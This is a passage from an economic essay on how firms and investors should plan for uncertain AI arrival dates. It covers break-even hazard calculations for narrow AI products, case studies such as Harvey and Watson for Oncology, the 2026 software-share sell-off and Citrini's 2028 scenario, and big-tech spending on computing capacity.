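### When flexible plans are too slow

A more basic problem with the two-year pilot is that AI may arrive before it ends. A pilot that begins in December 2026 ends in December 2028, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of expert-level AI by about then at 28%. The insurer might finish its pilot just as a competitor with no old systems takes its customers. In Tewari's model, the threat of losing customers lowers the value of both piloting and waiting. Sarma and colleagues warn that many of the preparations they recommend may not be ready in time on the shortest timelines, and advise starting with those that can be done quickly.

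One reader of Forethought's essay argued that most people working on AI's risks should go further and focus on early arrival, partly because work aimed at early arrival is more often useful if AI comes late than work aimed at late arrival is if AI comes early. The same is often true in business. A short lease is useful whether AI comes early or late, while a 30-year power station is hard to adapt if AI arrives unexpectedly in 2029. But it isn't true of moves that are hard to reverse, such as selling a sound business cheaply.

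Ord objects to overcautious plans for a different reason. In an interview summarised in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (80,000 Hours, 2026), he argues that people choose plans to avoid feeling foolish later, when they should choose the plan with the best expected result. A five-year project that would otherwise achieve ten times as much as the alternative is still the right choice if the risk of early arrival halves its expected value. Ord would prefer people to specialise in different dates, so that together they cover the range.

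A venture fund can reasonably specialise in one arrival date, because its clients can hold other investments for other futures. A household with one career and one pension bears the whole loss if it plans for the wrong date, so it has more reason to accept a lower expected return in exchange for some protection.

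## How narrow applications fare when general capability is slow or fast

A narrow application is an AI product built for one task or industry, such as a program that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram or one that checks contracts against a company's standard terms. Its maker has to pay for development before knowing how soon a general model will do the same job for anyone who asks. Many investors therefore assume that narrow products do well if general capability improves slowly and badly if it improves fast, which is roughly right for existing products but much less reliable for those not yet built.

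### What the customer pays for

Most narrow applications offer some mix of private data, a good fit with the customer's existing work, regulatory approval, a company that takes responsibility for mistakes, and a low running cost. Better general models weaken some of these advantages but barely affect others.

Private data is most valuable when the model needs it to do the job, as with a client's contracts or this morning's share prices. Such data may become more valuable as general models improve, because they can do more with it, although the customer often owns it and can take it to another supplier. Data used only for training protects a supplier less from competitors. Harvey, the best-funded company in legal AI, trained its own model on synthetic cases, public legal data and material from paid experts, without any customer data. A competitor with enough money could do much the same.

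Fitting into a client's workflow gives a narrow application only partial protection from general suppliers. According to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, the big general models now match or beat specialised legal models on standard tests, so legal AI firms have to compete on how well they organise the work and connect to a client's systems. But a general supplier may already own the program people work in. Microsoft put its new legal tools inside Word, so it doesn't have to persuade lawyers to open a new application, as Ambrogi (2026) points out in *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal*.

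Having regulatory approval and accepting liability remain valuable when models improve, much as bank charters and hospital licences do. This protection isn't permanent, because the maker of the general model can apply for the same approval and accept the same liability if the market is large enough.

Running costs can favor either narrow or general models. Harvey says that a model it trained to extract facts from large sets of documents gives better answers than the strongest alternatives at about a tenth of the cost. But general models get cheaper over time, so Harvey will have to keep retraining its model to stay ahead.

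In *SaaS Is Dead, Long Live SaS* (2026), PitchBook lists ten advantages, including distribution and security, that it expects established software firms to keep. It advises venture investors to avoid "wrappers", products that add little more than an interface to someone else's model.

### The break-even hazard

Suppose a product costs $20 million to build and earns $6 million a year, with no growth, and its investors require a return of 10%. In the displacement-hazard formula used earlier to value a firm, growth is now zero, so

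value = 6 / (0.10 + hazard).

Suppose a narrow AI product costs $20 million to build and earns $6 million a year until a general model replaces it, with future earnings discounted at 10% a year. If general models improve slowly and the risk of replacement is 5% a year, those earnings are worth 6/(0.10 + 0.05), or $40 million. If general models improve fast and the risk is 40% a year, the earnings are worth 6/(0.10 + 0.40), or $12 million. After the cost of building it, the product gains $20 million in the slow case and loses $8 million in the fast case.

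The project breaks even when its value equals its cost. Setting 6/(0.10 + hazard) equal to 20 gives 0.10 + hazard = 0.30, so the break-even hazard is 20% a year, which corresponds to an average life of five years. More generally,

break-even hazard = yearly earnings / building cost − discount rate.

The 20% hazard has to cover every way AI could end the earnings, including a supplier that copies the product and a customer that builds its own. An investor who can't tell whether the hazard will be 5% or 40% should build if the chance of 5% is above 29%. The earnings are worth 40 at the lower hazard and 12 at the higher one, so at a 29% chance their expected value is 0.29 × 40 + 0.71 × 12, or about 20, which is the cost of building.

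A head start also helps. If the product faces no hazard for two years and a 40% annual hazard after that, it is worth about $20.7 million, just enough to justify building it. This may be the most useful result for a planner, since it is easier to judge whether competitors are two years away than to estimate a permanent hazard.

### BloombergGPT and Watson for Oncology

In March 2023, the financial data company Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a language model trained largely on the company's archive of financial documents. Its developers, Wu and colleagues, reported in *BloombergGPT* (2023) that it beat general models of similar size on financial tasks. OpenAI had released the much more capable GPT-4 about two weeks before the announcement. Li, Chan and colleagues compared the two models later that year in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* On a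 test made up of series of connected questions about companies' financial reports, GPT-4 answered 76% correctly and BloombergGPT 43%.

Training on private data gave Bloomberg no lasting advantage over GPT-4, a better general model. The company's main business was safe because its customers pay for live prices, news and a way to trade with each other, which GPT-4 did not offer.

Similarly, general reasoning models forced Harvey to scrap an early legal model of its own, according to Sacra's *Harvey at $195M ARR* (2026). Its annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of its current subscriptions) still rose from $50 million in 2024 to an estimated $195 million in 2025. Law firms evidently cared more about the product than about who made the underlying model.

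IBM's Watson for Oncology failed even though no general model at the time could do anything comparable. IBM developed it with the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York to recommend cancer treatments, and sold it to hospitals around the world in the 2010s. In 2018, the journalists Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz reported in *STAT* that internal IBM documents described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. Doctors had trained the system on invented patients, only 635 for lung cancer and 106 for ovarian cancer. A Danish hospital dropped it after finding that its own doctors agreed with the recommendations in only about a third of cases. In 2022, IBM agreed to sell much of its health-data business.

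The $20 million product above would be worth $60 million with no displacement hazard. Watson for Oncology had almost no such hazard, but the low hazard added no value because the product didn't work well enough to earn the expected revenue. The same could happen to anyone who hopes to profit from slow general progress, since slow progress would also leave narrow products with weaker models.

### Hurricanes, acne, taxis and scans

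Google DeepMind's hurricane model is probably the clearest technical success among current narrow systems. Through September 6 of the 2026 season, it predicted storms' paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days, according to Michael Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026). It predicted storm strength about as well as the official forecasts did. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones.

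General progress poses little direct threat to the hurricane model, because a chatbot doesn't learn how the atmosphere moves just by getting better at reasoning. The more likely rival is another specialised weather model, perhaps one built with help from a general AI system. Much of the data needed to build one is public. The main users of hurricane forecasts are also public agencies, so the model's accuracy is weak evidence of whether an independent company could earn back the cost of making one.

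Nolla Health's main asset is permission for its AI to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, under a pilot that began in Utah on October 5, 2026. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (*Becker's Hospital Review*, 2026) describes the terms. The AI can choose only from a short list of skin treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

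The early stages save little of the physician's time, so most of the financial benefit has to come after the 500th patient. A better general model can't prescribe in Utah without the state's agreement, which may give Nolla enough of a head start to make a short-lived product profitable. But Utah already lets another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications, and it could approve more competitors. It could also end the pilot, and any yearly chance of that adds to the hazard in the formula and uses up part of the 20%.

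Robotaxis are much further along. Waymo completed 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, 50% more than a year before, according to state data analysed in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). The company was operating in 13 metropolitan areas by September 1 (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*). In late October it began adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage across five of its markets (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

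Waymo's problem is cost. Its cars drove 18% more miles in California in the third quarter than in the second but gave 3% fewer rides, and 47.9% of the miles had no rider aboard. Remote staff helped the cars about four times per 100 rides. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo may have been preparing cars for new territory, but the data don't show which. The collision rate fell to 6.0 per million miles, the lowest in the seven quarters of data. A general model that learned to drive would still need cars, depots and permits in each city, so chatbots pose little threat to Waymo. But cheaper driving software could let carmakers compete with it.

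Medical imaging has had many approved AI products for years. By July 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration had listed more than 1,200 AI-enabled medical devices, roughly three-quarters of them for radiology. But approval doesn't guarantee use. Zanardo, Visser and colleagues (2024) surveyed members of the European Society of Radiology and found that 48% of respondents used AI, up from 20% in 2018. The case for using AI is strongest in breast screening. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, Hernström and colleagues (2025) found that AI-supported screening detected 29% more cancers and cut the work of reading scans by 44%.

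Regulators usually approve an imaging product for a stated use, such as finding signs of a stroke on a head scan. A hospital may therefore need many products, and their makers pay for evidence and approval for each one. These costs protect existing products from competition by a general model, but they also discourage companies from making products for rare diseases. A company that won approval for a general model across dozens of uses could sell it to hospitals under a single contract and replace many of the existing products at once.

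### Legal and coding firms that depend on their rivals

Industry-specific AI companies have grown very fast even as general models improved. By September 2026, the legal AI company Harvey had more than $400 million in annual recurring revenue and more than 3,000 customers, up from 1,300 in March (Stanciuc, 2026, *Harvey closes a $550M round at a $15.6bn valuation*). Harvey (2026) gives the valuation as $15.5 billion and says that 80% of America's 100 largest law firms use its software. Revenue is also growing fast at Cognition, which makes the coding assistant Devin, and at several other AI application companies, according to The Information's *Inside Cognition’s Booming Growth, High Cash Burn*.

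Harvey is priced at $15.5 billion, about 39 times its revenue, which is hard to justify if the business is short-lived. At a 10% discount rate and a 5% chance each year that the business ends, Harvey would need a constant profit of $2.3 billion a year to justify that price. That profit is almost six times its present revenue before any costs. If the yearly chance were 40%, the profit would have to be $7.8 billion. Investors must therefore expect enormous growth before a general model takes the market.

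Customer retention is harder to judge than growth. More than half of Harvey's customers joined between March and September, so any with annual contracts have not yet had to decide whether to renew. Asplund reports in *$100M/year Harvey for the rest of the world* that some law firms have contracts with both Harvey and its Swedish rival Legora, and switch lawyers between them from project to project. Both companies can count such a firm as a loyal customer, even though it could easily drop either one.

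The evidence on AI companies' gross margins conflicts. Gross margin is the share of sales left after the direct cost of serving customers, which for these companies includes model fees. Bessemer, a venture capital firm, studied 20 very fast-growing AI companies and found an average gross margin of about 25%, compared with around 70% for mature cloud software, according to an August 2026 article by the Chinese business outlet LatePost. High Alpha's *Does It Pay to Be AI-Native?*, based on the investor's own data, gives a median of 75% for software companies built around AI and 80% for those that added it later, with identical retention in both groups. Most of the difference between the two studies is probably due to their samples, because companies chasing rapid growth often give away a lot of expensive computing.

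Low margins make a company very sensitive to its supplier's prices. Suppose the product that earns $6 million a year has $24 million in sales and $18 million in fees to a model supplier, for a margin of 25%. A 10% rise in the supplier's prices would cut earnings to $4.2 million. The break-even hazard would fall from 20% to 11%, even though general models had not improved.

The coding tool Cursor shows how bad this dependence can become. An employee quoted in *“AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路* (鲍) said that Cursor once supplied 40% to 50% of Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic then released its own coding tool, Claude Code, whose annualised revenue reached $2.5 billion by February 2026, about $500 million more than Cursor's at the time. LatePost reports that Cursor's gross margin was −23% in the quarter to January, or about −31% including the cost of free users. *Cursor price hikes push enterprises to Claude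 Code, and beyond* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some business customers moved to Claude Code when Cursor raised prices. Others used open-source tools instead of either company's product, which cut some coding bills by up to 97%.

Cursor's investors may still do very well. In April, SpaceX got the right to buy the company for $60 billion or pay it $10 billion instead. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has said that his Grok models improved markedly after training on Cursor's data. So an application can be worth a lot to one buyer even if it would struggle on its own, though few investors can count on finding such a buyer.

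Legal AI companies now face similar competition. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft all launched legal products between May and October 2026, and Anthropic's *Introducing artifacts for legal work with Claude* (2026) had announced more by late October. LawFuel's *Harvey Gets Harvey Specter. Legora Gets a Judge and a Law* (2026) notes that Harvey and Legora built their businesses on models they don't own. They are also partners in the rival products. OpenAI's legal launch included 26 plugins from legal technology companies, including both of them, according to Ambrogi's *Yesterday Came OpenAI’s Launch Into Legal* (2026). Partnership brings them customers but lets the supplier control the interface where lawyers start their work.

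So far this competition is easier to see in product launches than in lost sales. Microsoft's contract tool had about 1,800 users during six months of early access, and they kept roughly seven in ten of its suggested edits. Harvey's customer base is far larger, but the early access was a test programme, and Microsoft has since opened the tools to Copilot customers worldwide.

Harvey responded by training its own model, Tenet, on top of Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot lets others download and adapt. According to The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here*, the motive was that Harvey had been paying rivals, including its own investor OpenAI, every time it used their models. Training took about 150 advanced Nvidia chips two months, or roughly 220,000 chip-hours. Even at $10 per chip-hour, that would cost only about $2 million, not counting staff and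 expert-written data.

Tenet completes almost twice as many legal test tasks as Kimi K3, the model it started from. The gain was nine percentage points, which implies a rise from about 10% to a little under 20%. The standard is harsh, since a task counts as complete only if the answer meets every criterion, and there are about 50 on average. Even so, a law firm would still need to check most such work. Harvey has also replaced one dependence with another, because Kimi K3's licence requires companies that sell access to models to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot once their revenue passes $20 million a year. It isn't clear whether Harvey is such a company.

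### Is slow general progress good for narrow products?

Slow progress is usually good for someone who already owns a working product. The owner has already spent the $20 million, and the product is worth $40 million if progress is slow but only $12 million if it is fast. A supplier could reduce the owner's gain by raising prices, but it could also do that under fast progress.

The speed of progress also changes how much a product can earn and how much it costs, which matters to anyone deciding whether to build it. The table varies these assumptions, with amounts in millions of dollars.

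| Case | Cost | Yearly earnings | Hazard | Value | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 20 | 6 | 5% | 40 | +20 |
| Slow, and a weak model halves earnings | 20 | 3 | 5% | 20 | 0 |
| Fast progress | 20 | 6 | 40% | 12 | −8 |
| Fast, and AI halves the building cost | 10 | 6 | 40% | 12 | +2 |
| Small field, slow progress | 20 | 2.5 | 5% | 16.7 | −3.3 |
| Small field, fast and cheap to enter | 4 | 2.5 | 40% | 5 | +1 |

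A weak model can therefore cancel everything a product gains from a longer life, and Watson for Oncology shows that earnings can fall by much more than half. The risk is smaller if progress slows from the level of late 2026, at least in law and programming, where customers already pay for products built on today's models. It is greater where current models still fall short, because a product that needs another breakthrough to work gains nothing from having 20 years before more general AI could replace it.

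The assumption that AI will halve building costs looks too optimistic for now. Demirer and colleagues found a 30% rise in software releases. If that meant 30% more finished products for the same money, a $20 million product would cost about $15.4 million to build, and with a 40% hazard it would still lose $3.4 million.

Fast progress could help most in small fields, such as rare diseases or minor branches of law. When general models are weak, a company has to gather data, train a model and win approval separately for each field, so it will skip most of them. With a strong general model, adapting a product to one more field might cost $4 million, which the product would earn back even if it had a short life. But competitors could also enter cheaply. If a second company took half the sales, the product would earn $1.25 million a year and be worth $2.5 million, less than it cost to adapt.

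## What the 2026 fall and recovery of software shares showed about sector predictions

In early 2026, many investors sold software shares because they expected capable AI to ruin software companies soon. The S&P 500 software and services index, which covers the largest American firms in the industry, lost more than 26% between late January and its lowest point in April. Traders called the sell-off the "SaaSpocalypse", after "software as a service", meaning programs that customers rent over the internet. By 6 October the index had climbed to its highest level since November 2025, according to *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade* (Jose, 2026).

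The fall extended well beyond a few very large companies. An equally weighted index of 153 software companies dropped 23.8% by 10 April, according to 钛媒体's *2026企业软件AI发展趋势报告* (2026).

### Two threats to software revenue

*US software stocks hit 2026 highs as AI disruption fears fade* (Sunil, 2026) describes two investor fears, one of which was that customers would use tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code to build their own software. Suppose a company pays $500,000 a year for a program and its developers can copy the parts it uses within weeks. The company would still have to maintain the copy, and two engineers at $200,000 a year each would use up most of the saving.

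A software company can lose profit even if its customers never build their own replacements, because a believable threat to build one may be enough to win a discount. If the company has $100 million in sales and $75 million in costs, a 10% discount for every customer cuts its profit by 40%, from $25 million to $15 million.

The other fear was about seat pricing, which ties a seller's revenue to the number of staff its customers employ. This threat becomes serious only if many customers cut staff, whereas customers need only good coding tools to threaten to build their own software.

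### Citrini's scenario for 2028

The best-known version of the prediction, Citrini Research's *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS*, appeared on Sunday 22 February 2026. It is written as a memo dated June 2028 that looks back on two years of economic trouble. Citrini, a small investment research firm, developed the idea with the investor Alap Shah.

The trouble starts in software during 2026, when customers threaten to build their own programs and win discounts of 30%. ServiceNow, which sells software for running a large company's internal work, loses 15% of its licences at customers that cut 15% of their staff. It lays off its own workers to protect its profit and spends the savings on AI. Other threatened firms do the same, and their spending pays for better AI, which makes further layoffs possible.

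In early 2027, AI agents take over much of people's shopping. Travel sites, insurers and delivery apps lose the customers they had kept through inertia. The agents also look for ways around card fees of 2% to 3%, which hurts Mastercard and American Express.

The damage then spreads to the whole economy. In Citrini's account, white-collar workers hold half of American jobs and drive about three-quarters of discretionary spending. One of them, a product manager who earned $180,000 at Salesforce, ends up making $45,000 as an Uber driver. As workers like this cut their spending, the country enters a recession by the second quarter of 2027.

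After that, debts go bad. Private lenders had financed buyouts of software companies, assuming that customers would keep renewing their subscriptions. In September 2027 the customer-service software company Zendesk breaks the terms of a $5 billion loan. Life insurers turn out to hold a lot of similar debt, and markets crash in November. By June 2028 unemployment is 10.2%, the S&P 500 is 38% below its October 2026 peak, and lenders are starting to worry about the $13 trillion mortgage market.

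Citrini called this "a scenario, not a prediction", and its own forecasts were quite different. In its June *Macro Memo*, Citrini was still "medium-term bullish" on the American economy and American shares (Citrini, 2026).

### The market on 23 February

The S&P 500 fell 1% the next day, to 6,837.75 (WTOP, *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 2/23/2026*, 2026). A fund that holds software shares lost 4.8%, and DoorDash and American Express each lost more than 6.5% (Nazareth, *Stocks hit by AI-disruption fears as IBM tumbles*). Citrini had named many of the companies whose shares fell most, including ServiceNow, Mastercard and Visa (Kawa, *Software stocks crater as independent research piece details potential AI dystopian scenario*). Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this may have been the first AI sell-off partly caused by "a self-published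 work of fiction".

There was also bad news about tariffs. On the Friday before, the Supreme Court had struck down President Trump's "reciprocal" tariffs. Trump responded with a tariff on all imports, which he then raised from 10% to 15%, according to Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026). IBM shares fell 13%, their worst day since October 2000, after Anthropic said that Claude Code could help modernise programs in COBOL, an old language that runs mainly on IBM computers. Shares in CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, fell nearly 10%. Wealth Professional's *Stocks discover there is no “Liberation Day” from tariffs or AI risk* links the fall in cybersecurity shares to a new Anthropic tool that finds security flaws in code.

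Software shares had also been falling for weeks. Fortune's *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (2026) reported that shares in AppLovin, an advertising software company, fell 19.7% on 12 February even though its profit had beaten expectations. The sell-off had sped up after Anthropic released tools for legal, sales and marketing work, according to هيربرت (2026) in the Arabic-language *Financial Times* article *أسهم شركات البرمجيات تنجو من تراجع الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Even if Citrini's essay caused the whole 4.8% drop on 23 February, that drop was only about a sixth of what software shares lost by April.

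### Replies to the scenario

The most detailed rebuttal, *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (Flight, 2026), appeared two days after the essay. Frank Flight, of the trading firm Citadel Securities, objected mainly to how quickly events unfold in the essay. Job adverts for software engineers were up 11% from a year earlier, and the share of people who used AI for work every day was stable. New technologies have usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the remaining users have less to gain. Computing power is also limited, so if firms tried to automate most office work at once, its price would rise until people were cheaper for some tasks.

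Citadel Securities also made an accounting argument. When an economy produces more, the extra output has to show up as consumption, investment, government spending or net exports, so output cannot soar while total demand collapses. This is correct, and a good objection to what Citrini calls "Ghost GDP", output that never circulates through the real economy. It is a weaker objection to the rest of the scenario, in which output also falls once the recession begins. Total demand can also hold up while spending shifts between sectors, for example from restaurants to data centres.

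The two sides disagree about how replacing workers with AI would affect total demand. In one of Citrini's examples, a company that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its workers lose $30 million. AI suppliers receive half of that, and the company keeps the other half as profit or passes it on in lower prices. If the suppliers, shareholders and customers spend as much of the money as the workers did, total demand doesn't change. If they save most of it, demand falls unless the government makes up the difference.

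Citadel Securities expects democratic governments to do so. Commenters on the forum LessWrong, in a thread also called *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, made the same point and asked why the Federal Reserve couldn't create money and hand it out. Another commenter replied that a 95% chance of the right response still leaves a 5% chance of the wrong one, and that Citrini was writing about the 5%. This seems a fair defence of the essay as a warning, but it also means readers shouldn't treat the essay's scenario as the likely outcome.

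Other critics accepted that AI would become powerful but rejected the prediction of a crash. In *Good Things Are Good*, Barro thought that a crash caused by too much productivity growth made little sense. Bloch's *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE BOOM* is a companion scenario with the same premise but the opposite ending. In *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, Lichtenberg (2026) describes a possibility in between. In Britain in the late 18th and early 19th centuries, output per person grew while wages stagnated, a period economists call "Engels' pause". A repeat would be bad for households but could be very good for shareholders.

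### Which software shares recovered

The recovery began in late June, and the software index then had its best quarter since the spring of 2020. Jose credits strong earnings from Salesforce, ServiceNow and Accenture, along with partnerships between software companies and AI laboratories. Analysts raised their forecast for the sector's 2026 earnings growth from 13.8% at the end of March to 20.6% in October.

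That revision raises the expected level of 2026 earnings by only about 6% (1.206/1.138 ≈ 1.06), whereas the index rose by at least 35% from its April low. Most of the rebound must therefore have come from investors paying more for each dollar of expected 2026 earnings, probably because they were less worried about later years.

Software shares have since lost some of their gain. The index was up 5% for the year on 6 October, but by 26 November the software shares in the S&P 500 were slightly down for the year, Herbert reports. They still did better than chip makers' shares during November's slump in technology shares. Performance also varied enormously between software companies.

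| Company | Main products | Share price in 2026, to 26 November |
|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | Cybersecurity | +89% |
| CrowdStrike | Cybersecurity | +72% |
| Salesforce | Sales and customer records | Down more than 30% |
| Adobe | Design and document software | Down more than 30% |
| Intuit | Tax and accounting software | −58% |

Cybersecurity companies gained because AI makes customers worry more about break-ins and data leaks, so they spend more on protection. Companies that sell data infrastructure also did well. Microsoft recovered as investors decided that its many customers and sources of revenue made AI as much an opportunity as a threat. The S&P 500's indexes give larger companies more weight, so a recovery at Microsoft can raise an index while many smaller companies in it stay down.

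Salesforce is the most puzzling case. Its strong earnings helped start the recovery, but its shares were still down more than 30%. Investors evidently believed the profits it reported but doubted that they would last.

### HALO shares

As software shares fell, some investors moved money into companies whose physical assets AI can't easily replace. Financial writers usually credit Josh Brown, who runs the American firm Ritholtz Wealth Management, with the label for these companies, HALO, short for "heavy assets, low obsolescence". The investment bank Goldman Sachs then built a research framework around the label, and calculated that asset-heavy shares beat asset-light ones by 35% between early 2025 and February 2026.

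AI can explain only part of that lead, because the period starts about a year before the software sell-off. Goldman Sachs also attributes the shift towards tangible assets to higher inflation-adjusted bond yields, geopolitical tension and changes to supply chains, after a decade in which firms invested too little.

Goldman Sachs' *HALO Stocks in Emerging Markets Could Extend Rally as Heavy Industries Surge* (2026) explains how the bank applied the idea to emerging markets. Its analysts gave each company a capital intensity score that combines six measures, including the share of fixed assets and the burden of capital spending. Utilities, energy and telecommunications scored highest. The analysts then built one basket of 80 shares from the most capital-intensive sectors and another of 80 from the least, such as software, media and consumer retail. From late 2025 to 5 June 2026, the first basket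 would have returned 115% and the second 7%.

Those returns are hypothetical, because analysts put the basket together afterwards. The heavy basket also included semiconductor makers, which were booming at the time, so its lead partly reflects spending on AI rather than safety from AI.

Goldman names better earnings as the main cause. During 2026, analysts raised their forecasts for the heavy basket's earnings over the next 12 months by 45% and left those for the light basket unchanged. That would account for roughly half the gap in returns, and the rest came from investors paying more for the same expected earnings. The heavy shares were still 20% cheaper than the light ones relative to what the companies were expected to earn or own.

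In Europe, too, Goldman's heavy basket was well ahead of its light one for 2026 by late June. The lead has probably shrunk since then. Over the summer, American software shares had their best quarter in six years, and by late November chip shares had lost all their gains for the year.

The score measures how much equipment a company needs, and a heavy asset, such as an office tower, can still lose its customers.

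### Wrong, early or aimed at the wrong firms

The simplest reading of the recovery is that the prediction was wrong. *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't* (Henriques, 2026) calls the sell-off a "misguided panic" that hurt resilient companies along with weak ones. Analysts now expect the software industry's profits to grow by a fifth in 2026, so anyone who expected AI to destroy them that year was clearly wrong.

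One year of profits is weak evidence about later years, though, because software contracts often run for several years. Suppose all of a company's customers have three-year contracts, a third of the contracts expire each year at an even pace, and every customer wins the 30% discount in Citrini's scenario when they renew. Revenue from existing customers would be only about 5% below its starting level in the first year, then 15% below in the second and 25% in the third. A company that was also winning new customers could report growth in the first year while most of the loss was still to come.

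The prediction may have been early. Rebecca Wettemann, head of the research firm Valoir, told Reuters that the collapse "didn't happen anywhere near as fast" as some on Wall Street had expected. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management expects the real test in the second half of 2027, when more data-centre capacity might make AI coding a bigger threat.

People can say this about any failed prediction. It is useful only with a date and a measure, for example that large software companies will be earning less from their existing customers by the end of 2027. Being early is also expensive. Someone who bet against the software index at its April low had lost at least 35% by October, and being right about 2028 would not have covered that loss.

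Share prices best fit the third reading, that investors were right about the danger but misjudged which firms faced it. By 23 February, CrowdStrike shares had lost more than a quarter of their value for the year, but by late November they had more than doubled from that day's price. Shares in Intuit, which sells tax preparation software, fell instead, and tax preparation was one of the services that Citrini expected AI agents to take over.

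This reading benefits from hindsight. In February, many investors saw an AI tool that finds security flaws and sold CrowdStrike, although by November it was easy to explain why AI helps a cybersecurity company. Professional investors did little better. According to Herbert, hedge funds' favourite bet earlier in the year was to hold extra chip shares and few software shares, but by late November software was ahead. Kristina Hooper, a strategist at the investment firm Man Group, concluded that investors do not know who the winners and losers from AI will be.

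"Software" was too broad a category for investors to bet on, because it included both companies that sell protection against AI-assisted attacks and companies that sell forms an AI agent could fill in. The mistake about speed is fairly well established, but whether the share price losses at Salesforce, Adobe and Intuit were justified will depend on renewals over the next few years.

### Why the scenario cannot be scored yet

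A share price reflects what investors expect on average, so its movements are evidence about those expectations. In the earlier valuation, a 2% chance of displacement each year lowered a firm's value by a quarter, almost as much as the software index lost, yet the firm was still likely to last ten years. So even in April, prices were consistent with most software companies surviving for a long time. For the same firm, a fall as large as Intuit's would require about an 8% chance of displacement each year.

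The wider market took Citrini's scenario even less seriously. A 38% fall from 8,000, roughly the S&P 500's peak in the scenario, would take the index to about 4,960, which is 28% below its level just before the essay appeared. If traders assumed the scenario would bring exactly that 28% loss, and if none of the 1% drop on 23 February was due to tariffs, the drop would mean that they had raised their probability of the scenario by only about four percentage points. The rebound in software shares shows that investors became less afraid, but it can't show whether they were right to.

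The scenario has no probability attached, and its main events take place in 2027 and 2028. Octagon AI's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?* describes a prediction market on it that stays open until 1 July 2028. Until then, we can compare only the scenario's early steps with actual events.

American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026), down from 4.28% when Flight wrote his rebuttal. This is consistent with Citrini's scenario, in which the headline rate has not yet jumped by the end of 2026. But to reach the scenario's 10.2% by June 2028, the rate would have to rise by about a third of a percentage point every month, faster than in the financial crisis, when it took 22 months to go from 5% to 10%.

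The low unemployment rate is better evidence about seat pricing. If customers across the economy had cut 15% of their staff, unemployment would almost certainly be higher, so this threat to software revenue has hardly been tested. Office jobs could still be shrinking while other employers hire, and hiring had stalled by November.

Share prices could also match the scenario for different reasons. By late November the Nasdaq 100, an index of mostly technology companies, was more than 20% below its recent peak, which roughly fits Citrini's scenario, where the market peaks in October 2026. But chip shares led the real fall, partly because investors feared a political backlash against data centres after the midterm elections. In the scenario, the companies that build AI infrastructure keep prospering while the rest of the economy declines. A clearer test will come by the middle of 2027, when the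 United States is in recession in Citrini's scenario.

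## Whether spending on computing capacity pays under each timeline

Chip makers' profits depend on customers who order long before they know how much AI they will sell. A data centre takes a year or two to build or reserve, and some contracts for computing power run for twenty years. These orders are a very large bet on when AI will become profitable. Companies risk paying for idle machines if they order too much and turning customers away if they order too little.

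### What the companies spend and earn

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $210 billion on capital equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Microsoft's figure for the quarter comes from *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026).

| Company | Third quarter of 2026 | Planned for all of 2026 |
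|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion |

Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027. Their free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell 70% in a year to $62 billion, and it was negative in the third quarter at all of them except Microsoft.

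The two leading AI developers earn much less than this. Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter, up from $11.6 billion in the second and $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to the company's filing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI is private, so its figures come from leaks. Its annualised revenue was reportedly roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months before and 20% below its plan (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*). It expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year.

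About 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure goes on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years, and the rest goes on data centres. If the same split applies to all four companies and the data centres last 20 years, then by a rough calculation the $730 billion they plan to spend in 2026 must bring in about $139 billion a year after running costs to give investors a 10% return. OpenAI and Anthropic together have annualised revenue of about $131 billion, before any costs.

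The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the cloud companies also rent their computers to many other customers and use them for search and advertising. Some of Amazon's spending is unrelated to AI. But the $139 billion covers only one year's purchases, and next year's will be larger.

### How much capacity to order

Suppose a unit of computing capacity costs $10 million a year and brings in $30 million if customers use it. The company loses $10 million on each unit that sits idle and misses out on $20 million of profit for each unit that customers wanted but it didn't order.

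If *p* is the chance that demand will be high enough to use one more unit, the expected gain in millions of dollars from ordering it is

20*p* − 10(1 − *p*).

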